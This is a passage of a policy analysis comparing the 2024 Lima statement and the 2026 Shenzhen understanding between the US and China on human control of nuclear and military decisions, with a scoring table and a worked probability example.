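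No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Yang and Wang (2026) give China's account in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), published by the state news agency Xinhua. They report Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more, guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. They attribute this to Xi alone, and they use the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting him but "super intelligence" when reporting Trump. They list an action plan for "strategic stability" as the point both sides agreed on, and they mention neither military decisions nor nuclear weapons.

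Xi's phrase was not new either. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reported it from the Washington summit two months earlier, so Xi probably did not choose it to record a new concession about weapons. Trump, by contrast, warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The presidents may have agreed on military decisions and China preferred not to publish it, or Xi may have repeated his usual sentence and the Americans took it as a promise about weapons. The second explanation fits the documents more easily, but Bessent had just led the AI talks and returned from the meeting, so his account deserves some weight. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

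### Whether the Shenzhen understanding changes the Lima statement

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions or major military actions (Bessent); AI in general (China's account) |
| What humans must have | Control | Involvement (Bessent); control (China's account) |
| Record | Matching sentences in both governments' written accounts | An American television interview, and a different sentence in China's written account |
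| Who made the promise | Both presidents, according to both governments | Both presidents, according to Bessent; China quotes only Xi |
| Does the wording mention AI? | Only in the neighbouring sentences | Yes |

A nuclear strike is certainly a major military action, so Bessent's version would cover both nuclear strikes, the subject of the Lima statement, and conventional war. But it requires less of the human. A technician who switches on an automatic launcher is "involved" in whatever it later does, but it would be harder to argue that the technician controls the decision. If the Shenzhen understanding replaced the Lima statement, the nuclear promise would weaken.

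Nothing suggests that either government meant the Shenzhen understanding to replace the Lima statement, and an unwritten understanding that only one side has described is a weak substitute for a sentence that both published. The Shenzhen understanding is best read as leaving the Lima statement unchanged. It would widen that statement if China confirmed in writing that its promise extends to conventional military decisions. Until then, the Lima sentence is the better one to quote for an official who wants to hold Beijing to a commitment on nuclear weapons. Bessent's remarks are more useful for questioning Washington about its own conventional forces.

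### Did a vague promise open a channel?

Sullivan defended the Lima statement as a place to start. He thought the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, not that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. By this argument the vagueness was useful, because a more exact sentence would have failed as the Seoul wording did, leaving the governments nothing to build on. Two years later they had a dialogue and an agreed incident channel.

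The dates give this argument only modest support. The official AI dialogue of May 2024 came before the Lima statement, and the White House presented the leaders' points on AI as building on that dialogue. It is more plausible that talks led to the statement than the reverse, since the official dialogue then stopped for more than two years. When it resumed, the Treasury Secretary led the American side, and Xiao argues for it by citing the speed of AI development and a growing number of incidents with advanced systems. Both governments might have wanted that dialogue even without the Lima meeting.

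The statement may still have made later steps easier, because Xi had endorsed human control of a specific military decision. American officials could cite that precedent when they raised military AI again, though there is no public evidence that they did.

Sceptics can point out that no known launch procedure, deployment or exercise in either country has changed because of what the presidents affirmed in the Lima statement. But both governments were promising to continue what they said they already did, so outsiders could not tell success from failure this way. A better test is whether officials use the affirmation. If American negotiators asked in the AI dialogue how China applies it to a launch ordered in advance, and received an answer, the statement would have had a visible effect. The published descriptions of the new dialogue do not mention nuclear command.

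A channel can also close. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that such channels last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. One of their models is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. China cancelled those meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two presidents were still welcoming their resumption when they met in Lima. The AI dialogue has a broad scope and no published timetable beyond November 2026, so it meets the conditions less well than the maritime talks did.

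### Scoring the two understandings

The scores below run from 0, meaning a rival has nothing to rely on, to 3, meaning about as much assurance as a political promise can offer. They are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably move most of them by a point. Adding them up would be misleading, because a good score for form does not make up for having no way to check whether the promise is kept.

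| Criterion | Lima | Shenzhen | What would change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1 | 0 | Up: a written answer from both governments that activating a system in advance is not a human decision. Down: either government claims that it is |
| Form | 2 | 0 | Up: a single joint text with a notice period; for Shenzhen, any Chinese document that confirms Bessent's account. Down: either government disowns the sentence |
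| Membership | 2 | 1 | Up: Russia joins the same text. Down: China denies having agreed |
| Effect on beliefs | 1 | 0 | Up: independent evidence, such as an intercepted drill that stops when an officer refuses. Down: credible reports of an automatic launcher |
| Outside evidence | 1 | 0 | Up: reliable reporting on who must approve a Chinese launch. Down: China keeps many more missiles ready to fire on warning |
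| Cooperative checks | 0 | 0 | Up: an official exchange of definitions, then a demonstration at a training post |

The Lima sentence scores one point for wording because both governments used the same words for the key part. It scores no higher because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not specify when a person must make that decision. The two governments have no common wording for Shenzhen.

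On form, the two governments' matching accounts attribute the Lima promise to both heads of state, and each government can quote the other's website. A joint document would still be better, because neither president signed anything and either government could drop the sentence without notice. Bessent's interview is a public statement by a cabinet member, but he was describing a conversation, and China has not endorsed his description.

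The membership score gives credit for including both sides of a rivalry. The main gaps are Russia, which both Washington and Beijing must consider in their planning, and India, China's nuclear-armed neighbour. Russia might be easier to add than it once was. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three presidents announced agreements on nuclear risks in Shenzhen, although their statement on those risks promises only a dialogue. The bilateral Shenzhen understanding scores lower than the Lima statement because only one of its two supposed members has said it exists in the form Bessent described.

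The effect on beliefs was small and lopsided. Beijing learned almost nothing from the American half of the Lima statement, because the United States had made a wider promise in 2022. For Washington the Chinese half was new, but it followed a refusal. Suppose that in mid-2024 an American analyst saw a 5 per cent chance that China had an automatic launcher. Assume that China would refuse the Seoul text with probability 0.9 if it had such a system and 0.7 if it did not, and would accept the Lima sentence with probabilities 0.85 and 0.95. After both events the estimate is

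(0.05 × 0.9 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.03825 / 0.67 ≈ 5.7 per cent.

The Seoul refusal alone would have raised the estimate to 6.3 per cent. On these invented numbers, the Lima statement reversed about half of that increase and left the analyst slightly more worried than before the summit. Bessent's remarks should hardly change the estimate, since an American official's summary of what Xi said is no evidence about Chinese equipment.

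The Lima statement gets its point for outside evidence mainly because leaders are reluctant to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that case is weaker for China as it loads missiles into its silos. The Shenzhen understanding covers conventional operations, which happen far more often than nuclear alerts and leave more evidence. But it does not define "major" or "involved", so even an observer with a complete record of a Chinese or American operation could not tell whether it had broken the promise.

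Neither understanding provides for any cooperative check. The AI dialogue and the incident channel would merit a point if the governments used them to discuss nuclear command, but neither government has announced plans to do so. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have to spend time on tariffs. They could make a useful start there without negotiating anything new, by repeating the Lima sentence in a joint text and instructing their officials to exchange written answers on what counts as a human decision.
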